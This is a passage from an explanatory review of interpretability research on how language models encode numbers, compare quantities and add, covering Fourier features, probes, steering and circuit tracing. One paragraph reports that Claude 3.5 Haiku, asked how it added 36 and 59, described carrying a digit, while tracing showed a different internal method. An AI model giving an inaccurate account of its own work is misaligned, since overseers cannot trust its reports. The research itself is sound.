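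The same kind of direction affects comparisons. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and pushed the second person's vector along a birth-year direction. This changed more answers than a random push, mainly in the first half of the layers. They counted any changed answer, so the test doesn't show whether a later birth year moved the answer the right way. For latitude, the push had little more effect than a random one, but the model answered only 56% of those yes-or-no questions correctly without it.

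### A line or a curve

A model may store years along a curve even if a linear probe can find a direction in which the years steadily increase. Suppose the years from 1900 to 2000 lie on a half-circle, with 1900 at (−1, 0), 1950 at (0, 1) and 2000 at (1, 0). The horizontal coordinate rises with every year, so a probe finds such a direction. But an edit that moves 1900 horizontally to 2000 passes through (0, 0), which is equally far from every year.

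*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) found that release years in Llama 2 7B lie on a curve. An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year itself, whereas Modell's method searches for any smooth functions of the year that a linear probe can read and uses them to reconstruct the curve. On the reconstructed curve, each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s can be approximately separated from the others by its own linear score. This would be impossible if the years lay on a straight line, because a linear score that is higher for the 1980s than for the 1970s would be higher still for the 1990s. Modell could also steer the model's answers towards a chosen release year by moving its vectors along the curve.

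The shape may depend on the quantity. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for ages ("They are 47 years old") as a line, and those for temperatures too, but describes its vectors for dates ("The date is 1902") as a helix. These sentences contain the number, so they are closer to bare numerals than to Popper's birth year.

Straight-line edits can go wrong when the representation is curved. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), moving along a fitted curve took a model's answer through the days of the week in order, whereas a straight edit made it jump between non-adjacent days. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model had to estimate the average of a set of numbers. A straight edit from 300 towards 700 spread its predictions at 500 much more widely than an edit along the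 curve. The jumps in Popper's birth year could have the same cause, but common years and tokenization could also produce them.

A failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores a property, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby and colleagues, whose unpenalised probe for birth years in Llama-2-7B failed in this way, explain why. If the directions are principal components, a linear probe gives each one the weight

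w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between birth year and position along that direction, v is the variance of the positions, n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction with almost no variance can get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance.

They also used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that swapping it between two people would transfer the decade of birth. With no edit, the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the predicted decade and the second person's decade was 3.7 decades. Swapping the trained direction reduced it to 2.5. Some of the remaining error is presumably the model's own uncertainty about birth dates. The rest could arise because the model represents years along a curve that one direction can't fully capture, or because it keeps copies of the year at other tokens and layers.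 This experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Which years come after 1732?

In the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense, so the model has to raise the probability of a whole range of years that depends on the first date. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied how the smallest GPT-2 model does this. The total probability of the later years minus that of the rest averaged 81.7%, which means roughly nine tenths of the probability went to valid years. Most of that went to the first 15 to 20 years after the start date, perhaps because few wars last longer.

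To find the components responsible, the researchers gave selected components input from a sentence with the start year 1701, for which almost every ending is valid. A few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 do most of the remaining computation. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of all later years, while the one in layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. When only these heads and MLPs received the real start year, the model kept 89.5% of its original performance.

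No single neuron can do the comparison. For a start year s, the neurons of an MLP change the logit of an ending y by

Σ a_k(s)·v_k(y),

where a_k(s) is the activity of neuron k and v_k(y) is its fixed effect on that ending. One neuron can only make the same pattern stronger or weaker, but the cutoff has to move with s. Several neurons with different patterns can move it together, and the ten most important in layer 10 already give a rough version of "later than s".

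Hanna and colleagues plotted the vectors that enter these MLPs and found that the start years also lie in order along an arc. Removing the arc's dimensions hardly affected the answers, which suggests that the model doesn't depend on the arc to read the year. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the attention heads' output only lowered the score from 81.7% to 64.7%.

The mechanism also works for price ranges such as "from $ 1732 to $ 17". But it activates even when the second number should be smaller, so GPT-2 wrongly favours larger numbers after "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" and for wars dated BC. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorised answers and a general understanding of "greater than".

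### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A length combines a number with a unit, and the larger number can belong to the smaller length. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They used metric and imperial units of length and mass. The correct answer depends on the sign of

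log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂,

where r is the number and s is the size of the unit. With logarithms to base 10 and metres as the base unit, the example gives about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models were accurate when this margin was far from zero, but much less so when it was close.

Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer over the other. The table shows the R² of several predictions for Qwen3-4B-Base and metric lengths. A near tie is a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction.

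| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences in number and in unit | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

In a near tie between different metric units, the larger number always comes with the smaller unit, so the model's preference depends on whether the number or the unit has more influence. In the table, keeping number and unit separate predicts the errors much better when each difference is reduced to its sign. With the exact differences, it does little better than a common scale.

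To test what the model uses to answer, Sasaki and colleagues trained subspaces with distributed alignment search. They took the difference in numbers from one question and the difference in units from another, and inserted both into a third. At layers 8 to 20, the answer matched the new combination about 88 to 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Inserting two lengths on a common scale also worked better than chance, but less well than inserting the differences at every layer they reported. The model therefore seems to hold some information about the lengths on a common scale, but to rely more on comparing number with number and unit with unit.

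Adding the exact difference in log numbers to the exact difference in log units always gives the right answer without converting anything to metres, so this way of comparing isn't inherently a shortcut. The evidence that the model makes the comparison crudely comes from its errors and from the predictions in the table, not from the intervention.

Models that write out their reasoning often convert units. When Qwen3-4B-Thinking compared 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it wrote that the first length is 45.97 mm and chose the second.

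## Why does training produce these encodings?

47 and 57 are each a single token in Llama 3, so the model can learn that they end in the same digit only from how people use numbers in text. Fu and colleagues studied how that happens by comparing many existing models and training their own on altered text. They found that the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 have different causes from the readable last digit.

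### Round numbers in text

Spikes appeared in every text-trained system that Fu and colleagues examined. These included transformers, newer recurrent models such as Mamba, which process one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size state, and the older methods GloVe and FastText, which give each word one fixed vector. The researchers also found spikes at the same periods without using a model, by counting how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training corpus and applying the Fourier transform to the counts.

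The counts are periodic because people prefer round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, analysed 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. One likely reason is that a round number can stand for a range of values, so a speaker may describe an audience of 99 as 100 people. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, studied the numbers up to 99 in books in six languages. The frequency of a number n fell roughly as 1/n², but numbers divisible by 10, 5, 3 or 2 were more common than expected for their size. The effect was by far the largest for 10 and smallest for 3 and 2.

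If the counts of how often each number appears peak once every ten numbers, their spectrum has power at period 10 and all its harmonics. Extra peaks at multiples of 5 strengthen periods 5 and 2.5, and a preference for even numbers strengthens period 2. An embedding that reflected only how common each number is would therefore also have spikes in its spectrum, even if it didn't help distinguish numbers ending in 3 from those ending in 7.

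### Why a spike does not separate the digits

Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using Llama 3's tokenizer. They then trained linear classifiers to read a number's remainder after division by T from its embedding. Their score is Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T).

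For the last digit, the transformer's score, multiplied by 100, was 85.4, which means the classifier got 87% of the numbers right. The LSTM scored no better than chance, although it had more power at period 10 and its harmonics than the transformer did.

Their theorem explains how this is possible. It starts from the link between spikes and class averages given earlier for the last digit. In general, if μ_r is the average embedding of all numbers with remainder r, μ is the average over all N numbers, Φ_T is the total power at period T and its harmonics, and T divides N, then

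Φ_T / N = (1/T) Σ |μ_r − μ|², summed over r from 0 to T−1.

A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so the Fourier transform gives their embeddings the same weight, and only their average affects the result. The spike at period 10 therefore measures how far apart the averages for different last digits are, but not how widely the embeddings scatter around those averages.

The theorem shows that if Φ_T is zero, all the class averages coincide and no linear probe does better than chance. It also shows that Φ_T can be arbitrarily large while every linear probe does at most marginally better than chance.

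The proof of the first part covers only classifiers that rely on differences between averages. Suppose four even numbers have the one-dimensional embeddings −3, 1, 1 and 1, and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1 and −1. Both averages are zero, yet labelling positive embeddings even and negative ones odd classifies six of the eight numbers correctly. Logistic regression, which Fu and colleagues use for their linear probes, wouldn't find this rule if trained on all eight numbers, because when the averages are equal, its loss is lowest with every weight at zero. The exception therefore matters little for their experiments.

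For the second part, they construct an embedding with a single entry,

e(n) = A·r + B·m,

where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n. With T = 10, the number 47 has r = 7 and m = 4. The table uses the numbers from 0 to 99 with A = 1 and two values of B.

| Number | r | m | e(n) with B = 0.05 | e(n) with B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 7 | 4 | 7.20 | 87 |
| 48 | 8 | 4 | 8.20 | 88 |
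| 57 | 7 | 5 | 7.25 | 107 |

In both columns, the averages of neighbouring classes are exactly 1 apart, so the power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same. With B = 0.05, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.45, and those ending in 8 start at 8, so nine cuts along the line separate the ten digits perfectly.

With B = 20, the embeddings lie in numerical order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 ten times. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit. Within an interval, every full run of ten numbers contains that interval's digit once, and each of the nine cuts can add at most one more correct answer. The classifier therefore gets at most 19 of the 100 numbers right. With 1,000 numbers, the limit falls to 10.9%.

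A real embedding has many entries, so the direction of the scatter matters as well as its size. For each direction v, one can compare the spread between class averages with the spread within classes:

(vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v),

where S_B is the covariance matrix of the class averages and S_W is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around them. The ratio is 400 in the first version of the example and 0.0025 in the second. A model can avoid the problem in the second version by keeping size and last digit in different directions, as the helix does. The LSTM's highest ratio over all directions was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its scatter within classes was very uneven across directions, and Fu and colleagues conclude that it buries the periodic signal.

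### What the text has to contain

To find out which features of the text make the last digit readable, Fu and colleagues retrained the same transformer with different information removed:

- **Fewer numbers together.** They left the text unchanged but divided each sequence into segments with at most eight, two or one number tokens, and blocked attention between segments.
- **Shorter context.** They cut the text into windows of 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens.
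- **Swapped numbers.** They replaced the numbers in each text with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus, which preserves typical number sequences but pairs them with the wrong words.
- **Resampled numbers.** They replaced every number token with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is overall.

| Training condition | κ for the last digit | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 | 86.9% |
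| At most eight numbers together | 77.2 | 79.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 74.8% |
| At most two numbers together | 53.0 | 57.7% |
| One number at a time | 45.0 | 50.5% |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 | 46.5% |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 | 35.9% |
| Resampled numbers | chance | about 10% |

The spikes were nearly identical in all these models. They survived even when the numbers were random, so they require nothing beyond the frequencies.

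When the model processes only one number at a time, it can't learn about digits from sums, lists or date ranges, which contain several numbers. The last digit of about half the numbers can still be read from its embeddings, so the surrounding words must carry some of the information. When the numbers are swapped, the surrounding words are wrong, but sequences of numbers still carry a weaker signal.

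It isn't obvious which words are responsible. Words like "nearly" and "over" often come before round numbers, which would help identify a final 0, but it is hard to see what would distinguish a final 3 from a final 7.

The original transformer scored 96.1 for the remainder after division by 2, 63.5 for division by 5 and 34.9 for division by 4, and was near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is surprisingly low, since the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. But a linear classifier for this remainder needs a single output that is high for both 3 and 8, which are opposite each other on a digit circle, and only waves of period 5 or 2.5 can provide one. The low score therefore suggests that this model has a clearer wave of period 10 than of those two periods. The eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed all scored above 98 for both division by 5 and the last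 digit.

During training on ordinary text, the power of the spikes and the accuracy of the classifiers rose smoothly together. This differs from grokking, in which a small network trained on modular arithmetic memorises its examples and then, much later, suddenly generalises.

The readable digits may also help with later learning. When fine-tuned on six- and nine-digit addition, the original model learned faster than the one with resampled numbers. However, resampling also destroys all the other information about numbers in the text, including which ones are similar in size, so the advantage may not come from the digits.

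### Architecture and optimizer

Different networks trained on the same text produce different results. Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with two modern recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, using two optimizers (procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training). The table gives κ for the last digit.

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
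| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The choice of optimizer noticeably changes the scores, but neither optimizer is better for every network. The LSTM, trained with AdamW, scored at chance with both twelve layers and four. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the number counts, which suggests that its number embeddings encode little besides how often each number occurs.

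Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are also recurrent, so recurrence can't be the obstacle. Residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39 for the last digit and 85 for even versus odd. They also made the scatter within classes more even, reducing the ratio between its largest and smallest variance in any direction from 8,569 to 1,048.

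Transformers trained on ordinary text don't always learn regular number embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues found little wave-like structure in OLMo 2 32B, although smaller models in the same family have it.

### Learning the circles from addition

A transformer can also learn to encode readable remainders without training on natural text. Fu and colleagues trained randomly initialized transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into up to three tokens, both optimizers (AdamW and Muon) produced sharp spikes in the spectrum and nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When all numbers and sums were below 1,000, and so were single tokens, the scores stayed near chance. The spectra differed between runs, and with Muon the peaks had no relation to the decimal periods. Only one of the two AdamW runs eventually learned to add pairs it hadn't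 trained on.

The difference comes from what happens when a sum exceeds 999. In 251,600 + 132,700 = 384,300, the last tokens are 600 and 700. They add up to 1,300, but the model has to output the token 300. In general, each output token satisfies

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where the carry is 0 or 1. A wave fits this wrap-around only if a whole number of its periods fits into 1,000, which is true of periods 2, 5 and 10. These models also use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so the requirement acts directly on the number embeddings. If no sum exceeds 999, nothing wraps around, and the problems give no reason to prefer one set of periods over another.

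The researchers trained two models on six-digit addition, one whose tokenizer splits numbers into three-digit tokens and one whose tokenizer gives most numbers a single token. Only the first developed the spikes and readable remainders, so number length isn't the cause.

They then changed the number base of the additions:

| Base | Remainders that become readable |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
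| 16 | none |

The periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore come from the way people write numbers, not from the transformer architecture. Fu and colleagues use the Chinese remainder theorem to explain the base 16 result. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5. Addition modulo 16 can't be split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

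This explanation goes beyond the argument about wrap-around, which alone is not enough to account for readable remainders. In base 16, waves of periods 2, 4, 8 and 16 would also fit the wrap-around perfectly, and the parity of a sum still depends only on the parities of the two numbers and any carry, yet the model didn't even learn parity. Base 16 is only one negative case, but experiments in other bases could test the explanation, which predicts readable remainders in base 12 (3 × 4) and none in bases 8, 9 and 25.

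### What pretrained embeddings contribute

Zhou and colleagues had earlier compared pretrained models with models trained only on addition. They used numbers up to 260, so each operand and each sum was a single token. The later results suggest that training on such problems does little to produce decimal waves. GPT-2-XL reached 94.44% accuracy when trained from scratch and 99.74% when fine-tuned after pretraining. The model trained from scratch had no spikes and was often off by one, as one would expect if it only approximated the size of the answer.

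The contrast was much larger in GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Trained from scratch, it reached 53.95% accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained token embeddings, kept them fixed and randomly initialized all other parameters, it learned much faster and reached 100% in each of five runs. The layers can evidently learn to add if they start with good number vectors, but training on small sums alone doesn't reliably produce such vectors.

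Pretrained embeddings also encode approximate size, so the experiment doesn't show that the waves caused the improvement. Removing only the periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 before training would show how much those periods contribute.

### Waves from word statistics

These experiments identify the conditions under which remainders become readable, but they don't explain why training on text would lead a model to represent anything as a wave. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on how often words occur near each other.

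The theory applies to word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from pairs of nearby words. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability that they occur together, and P_i and P_j their separate probabilities. Training makes the dot product of the two embeddings approximate

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

which is positive if the words occur together more often than by chance. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words such as the months, M_ij depends only on the distance between i and j. January and February would then have the same value as November and December.

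Suppose that we apply this to the four seasons, with a value of 1 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The vectors

√½ · (cos θ, sin θ, 1), with θ = 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°,

reproduce all these values exactly, because the dot product of two of them is ½(cos(θ₁ − θ₂) + 1). The third entry is the same for every season, so what distinguishes them is their position on a circle.

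If M depends only on distance around a cycle, each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Shifting a wave changes its starting point but not its period, so the eigenvectors of such a matrix are waves. The principal components of the embeddings are therefore pairs of sines and cosines. The Fourier transform of M, taken as a function of distance, determines how large each pair is. When M falls smoothly with distance, the wave with the longest period is the largest, and the months form a circle with one turn per year. The next wave, with two turns per year, bends the circle into a saddle.

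Karkada and colleagues found this geometry both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested the assumption behind it on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The distance between two months alone explained 87% of the variation in how often they occur together. The paper also extended the theory to other symmetries, such as those among major and minor chords, and correctly predicted that chords in Bach's chorales would lie on interleaved circles.

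Years don't form a cycle, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. The co-occurrence of two years falls roughly exponentially with the time between them, and the resulting waves have amplitudes proportional to

√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)),

where k is a wave's frequency and σ describes how slowly co-occurrence falls. The slowest wave mostly rises from the earliest year to the latest, which is why a linear probe can read dates. The faster ones bend the line and add ripples. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve has kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that distance in time is no longer all that matters.

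The circle of months doesn't depend on the months occurring together. Karkada and colleagues replaced all co-occurrences between months with the values expected by chance, and the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are more common near some months than others. Ten of these words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In a similar test, Fu and colleagues trained a model on one number at a time, and it still encoded the last digit, but nobody has identified which words carry information about the last digit as seasonal words do about the month.

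Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a related explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained small networks to compress records of which words occur in passages of internet text. Correlations between the words produced cyclical structures, which were more common when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

Karkada and colleagues tested their theory on months, years and US states, and it doesn't yet account for remainders. In its formula for years, amplitude falls steadily as frequency rises, so a wave of period 10 would be weaker than one of period 11 or 12, with no spike. The theory also divides out how common each word is, but in the model trained on resampled numbers, how often each number appeared was enough by itself to produce spikes. In Gemma 2 2B, years that share a last digit, such as 1735 and 1835, did have similar vectors,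 but the researchers attribute this to its tokenizer, which splits numbers into digits.

The proofs cover only word embeddings, which seem to capture remainders less well than transformers do. Trained on the same text, word2vec scored 29.3 for the last digit and the transformer scored 85.4. A transformer that processed one number at a time still scored 45.0, so co-occurrence between pairs of words is probably only part of the explanation.

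To extend the theory to remainders, researchers could measure whether numbers that differ by a multiple of 10 occur together unusually often. Suppose 23 occurs with 33 more often than with 32 or 34, after correcting for how common each number is, and the same holds for other last digits. Co-occurrence would then have a component of period 10, and the theory would predict a wave with the same period in the encodings. If only round pairs such as 20 and 30 stand out, the assumption that co-occurrence depends only on distance is false.

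## How do approximate size and exact remainders combine into a sum?

After training, the vectors for 47 and 38 hold each number's approximate size and remainders. To answer "47+38=", the model needs the same information about the sum. A rough size, such as "within 5 of 85", leaves eleven possible answers, and only 85 has a remainder of 5 when divided by 10.

The remainders are easy to add because each period gives a small problem of its own, as Goodfire explains for Llama 3.1 8B. For 47+38, the problems are:

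- **Period 2:** 1 + 0 = 1, so the sum is odd.
- **Period 5:** 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 0, so the sum is a multiple of 5.
- **Period 10:** 7 + 8 = 15, which leaves 5, so the sum ends in 5.

As in a residue number system, no carry passes from one problem to another. The 1 that a person would carry into the tens column shows up instead in the rough size, which is near 85 rather than 75.

### Adding up the waves

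The two kinds of information can combine in the logits. Suppose that the final vector holds the sum's position on a circle of period T, and that the weights that produce the logits place every possible answer n on the same circle. A logit is a dot product, and the dot product of the two positions is

cos(2π·85/T)·cos(2πn/T) + sin(2π·85/T)·sin(2πn/T) = cos(2π(n − 85)/T).

Each circle therefore adds a wave to the logits that peaks at 85 and again every T numbers. Two numbers below 100 add up to at most 198, so a wave of period 200 peaks only once in that range and can serve as the rough estimate. If all the waves have the same height, some of the possible answers score as follows:

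| Answer | Period 200 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.95 |
| 80 | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| 84 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1.12 |
| **85** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4.00** |
| 86 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1 | 1.12 |
| 95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.95 |

The broad wave is almost the same height at 84 as at 85, and the short waves are the same height at 75 as at 85. The total is highest at 85 because the short waves are lower at nearby numbers such as 84, while the broad wave is lower at more distant numbers such as 75.

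The broad wave only needs to peak within 5 of the correct answer, 85. If it peaks at 89, for example, 85 still scores higher than 95. A larger error can change the answer but not its last digit. The three short waves give 85 a total of 3 and give numbers with a different last digit at most 0.5, and the broad wave can offset only 2 of that difference of at least 2.5. A model that worked like this would make errors that are multiples of 10.

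The lead of 85 over 75 and 95 is only 0.05, but medium periods can widen it. Adding waves of periods 20, 50 and 100, which Llama 3.1 8B also has, raises the score of 85 to 7 and leaves 75 and 95 at about 4.1. The next-highest score is then 5, for 185, which would tie with 85 without the period-200 wave. Feucht and colleagues saw an "echo" in which 114 became more likely along with 14. This may have a similar cause, since they found that the longest periods matter little when the model reasons about months.

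Zhou and colleagues did this with waves from a real model, their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", they added the five strongest waves in the final logits. The total peaked at the right answer, 108, even though the longest wave, with a period of 520, did not peak exactly there.

### Why not add along a line?

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997). Adding two numbers' positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100. They counted a sum as correct if the number nearest to the total was a+b.

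A linear fit with an R² of 0.997 leaves too much error for reliable addition. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so the unexplained 0.3% of variance corresponds to a typical error of 1.6 in each number's position. Adding two positions raises the typical error to about 2.2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum is within half a unit of the right answer about 18% of the time, which agrees with the result. To be right 80% of the time, the fit would need an R² of about 0.9999.

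Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the use of circles to the way people add with decimal digits rather than slide rules, which require reading the result off a continuous scale.

They call this test preliminary, and an important weakness is that they did the addition themselves, outside the model. The vector for 47 after the first layer is the same in every sum, so its deviation from the line is fixed rather than random, and later layers could in principle learn to correct for it. A network can also learn to add quite precisely without periodic features. The GPT-2-XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch had none, but its answers were never off by more than 2. That network only had to learn addition, whereas a language model also uses its number vectors for prices, dates and page numbers, and may find it easier to keep a few rough circles than one extremely precise line.

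### Removing long or short waves

If approximate size and remainders do separate jobs, removing either should cause its own kind of mistake. Zhou and colleagues tested this on their fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, using addition questions worded in five ways.

Multiplying the output of each attention and MLP module by the matrix that turns the final vector into logits gives the amount that module adds directly to the logit of every possible answer. When the model added 15 and 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all the even numbers, and the strongest short-period components from the attention module in layer 40 had periods 5 and 10. Applying the same matrix to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer gives an early prediction of the answer. Between layers 20 and 30, these predictions were usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer.

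They then filtered the outputs. For an output vector x, the filter finds the closest vector y for which

B·F·W·y = 0.

Here W turns y into logits for the numbers, F rewrites the logits as a sum of waves, and B selects the waves to delete. Zhou and colleagues set the boundary between short and long periods at 10.4, so the short group contains the periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2. They applied the filter in every layer.

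| Waves removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.74% |
| Long, from attention | 99.12% |
| Short, from MLPs | 98.10% |
| Short, from attention | 78.36% |
| Long, from MLPs | 35.89% |
| Short, from both | 27.08% |
| Long, from both | 5.94% |

As expected, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10 when the MLP outputs lacked long waves, and by less than 6 when the attention outputs lacked short waves.

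Removing the 211 short waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while removing the 49 long waves lowers it by 64. The damage therefore doesn't depend simply on how many waves the filter removes.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly works out its remainders. The table supports this only as a tendency. Removing short waves lowers accuracy by 21 points in attention and 2 in the MLPs, but by 73 points in both at once, so each part can compensate for much of what is removed from the other. The same is true of long waves. Removing them from attention seems to make little difference unless they are also removed from the MLPs, in which case accuracy falls from 36% to 6%.

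The experiment also suggests that the estimate of the sum's size is fairly precise. Without any short waves, the model still gets 27% of the sums exactly right, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 if its errors are normally distributed. The wave of period 520 alone gave the right answer less than 4% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 under the same assumption. Many long waves together can form a much narrower peak than any one of them, so the short waves only have to determine the last few units.

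Models without fine-tuning, such as GPT-J, make similar mistakes, which suggests that this division of labour does not arise only from training on addition alone. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounts a long series of items, its answer is often exactly 100 too low.

Feucht and colleagues found more direct evidence in an unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B, where two neurons together record whether a sum is odd or even. When they switched off just these two while the model answered questions about months, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The table of waves predicts this shift, since removing the period-2 column shrinks the lead of 85 over 84 and 86 from 2.88 to 0.88 but leaves its lead over 75 and 95 unchanged.

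### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of Claude's MLP layers, rather than looking for waves. This network has 30 million features, each active on only a few inputs. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of which features activate which others on the way to the answer.

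To find out what a feature responds to, they plotted its activity at the "=" for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for "the sum is near 92" forms a diagonal band in such a plot, and one for "6 plus 9 in the units" forms a grid of dots. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two main paths:

1. **Rough size.** Features for a number near 57 feed into one for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds into one for "the sum is near 92".
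2. **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 9 feed into one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which feeds into one for "the sum ends in 5".

Both paths then raise the score of 95. The rough path's estimate of 92 is off by 3, but that is close enough to pick out 95, since the other numbers ending in 5 are at least 7 away from 92.

The rough path has to be more precise than the tens digits. If it recorded only that one number is in the thirties and the other in the fifties, the sum could be anything from 80 to 98, and knowing that it ends in 5 would not settle whether it is 85 or 95. A path that estimates the size of the whole number does not need a carry to choose between them, unlike a method that handles the tens digits separately. The digit-by-digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues describe in Llama 3 8B appear to handle them separately.

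The last-digit path depends on what Lindsey and colleagues call lookup table features, each of which responds to one combination of inputs, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication, which is 1959 (the year before the first volume) plus 36, or 1995. Other features supply the approximate size by indicating that the journal was founded around 1960. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected if the last-digit path works separately.

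When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described a different method, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer in this conversation too and found the same features as for the sum alone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method for doing it because text doesn't show how to add in a single pass.

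The graph doesn't fully rule out a carry. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does. A carrying mechanism could exist in the part they can't see. But the two paths they found, neither of which involves carrying a 1, are enough to explain the answer.

### Comparing the two studies

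Both studies found one process that gets close to the answer and another that determines its last digit. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because their methods have different weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues decided in advance to divide the logits into waves, so they were likely to describe whatever they found as waves. But they also removed those waves from the model and measured the effect on 3,420 test questions. Lindsey and colleagues made no assumption about periods, but they labeled their features by hand and examined a few prompts in detail.

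Their descriptions of the second process differ. In GPT-2-XL, waves of different periods each favour some of the possible answers, while in Claude, a feature responds to a particular pair of digits. The descriptions are compatible. A feature that is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 has period 10 in each number, so a network can build it from waves of period 10 and their harmonics. The description of Claude doesn't separate periods 2 and 5, and it leaves open whether Claude's number vectors contain circles.

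The studies can't confirm each other's findings on which parts of the network do which job. The second network that Lindsey and colleagues trained replaces only Claude's MLP layers, and they copied the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. If attention supplied most of the remainders in Claude, as it does in GPT-2-XL, their graph could easily fail to show it. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least some of the work on remainders happens in an MLP layer, since one contains the two odd-even neurons.

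## Which parts of the network carry out the addition?

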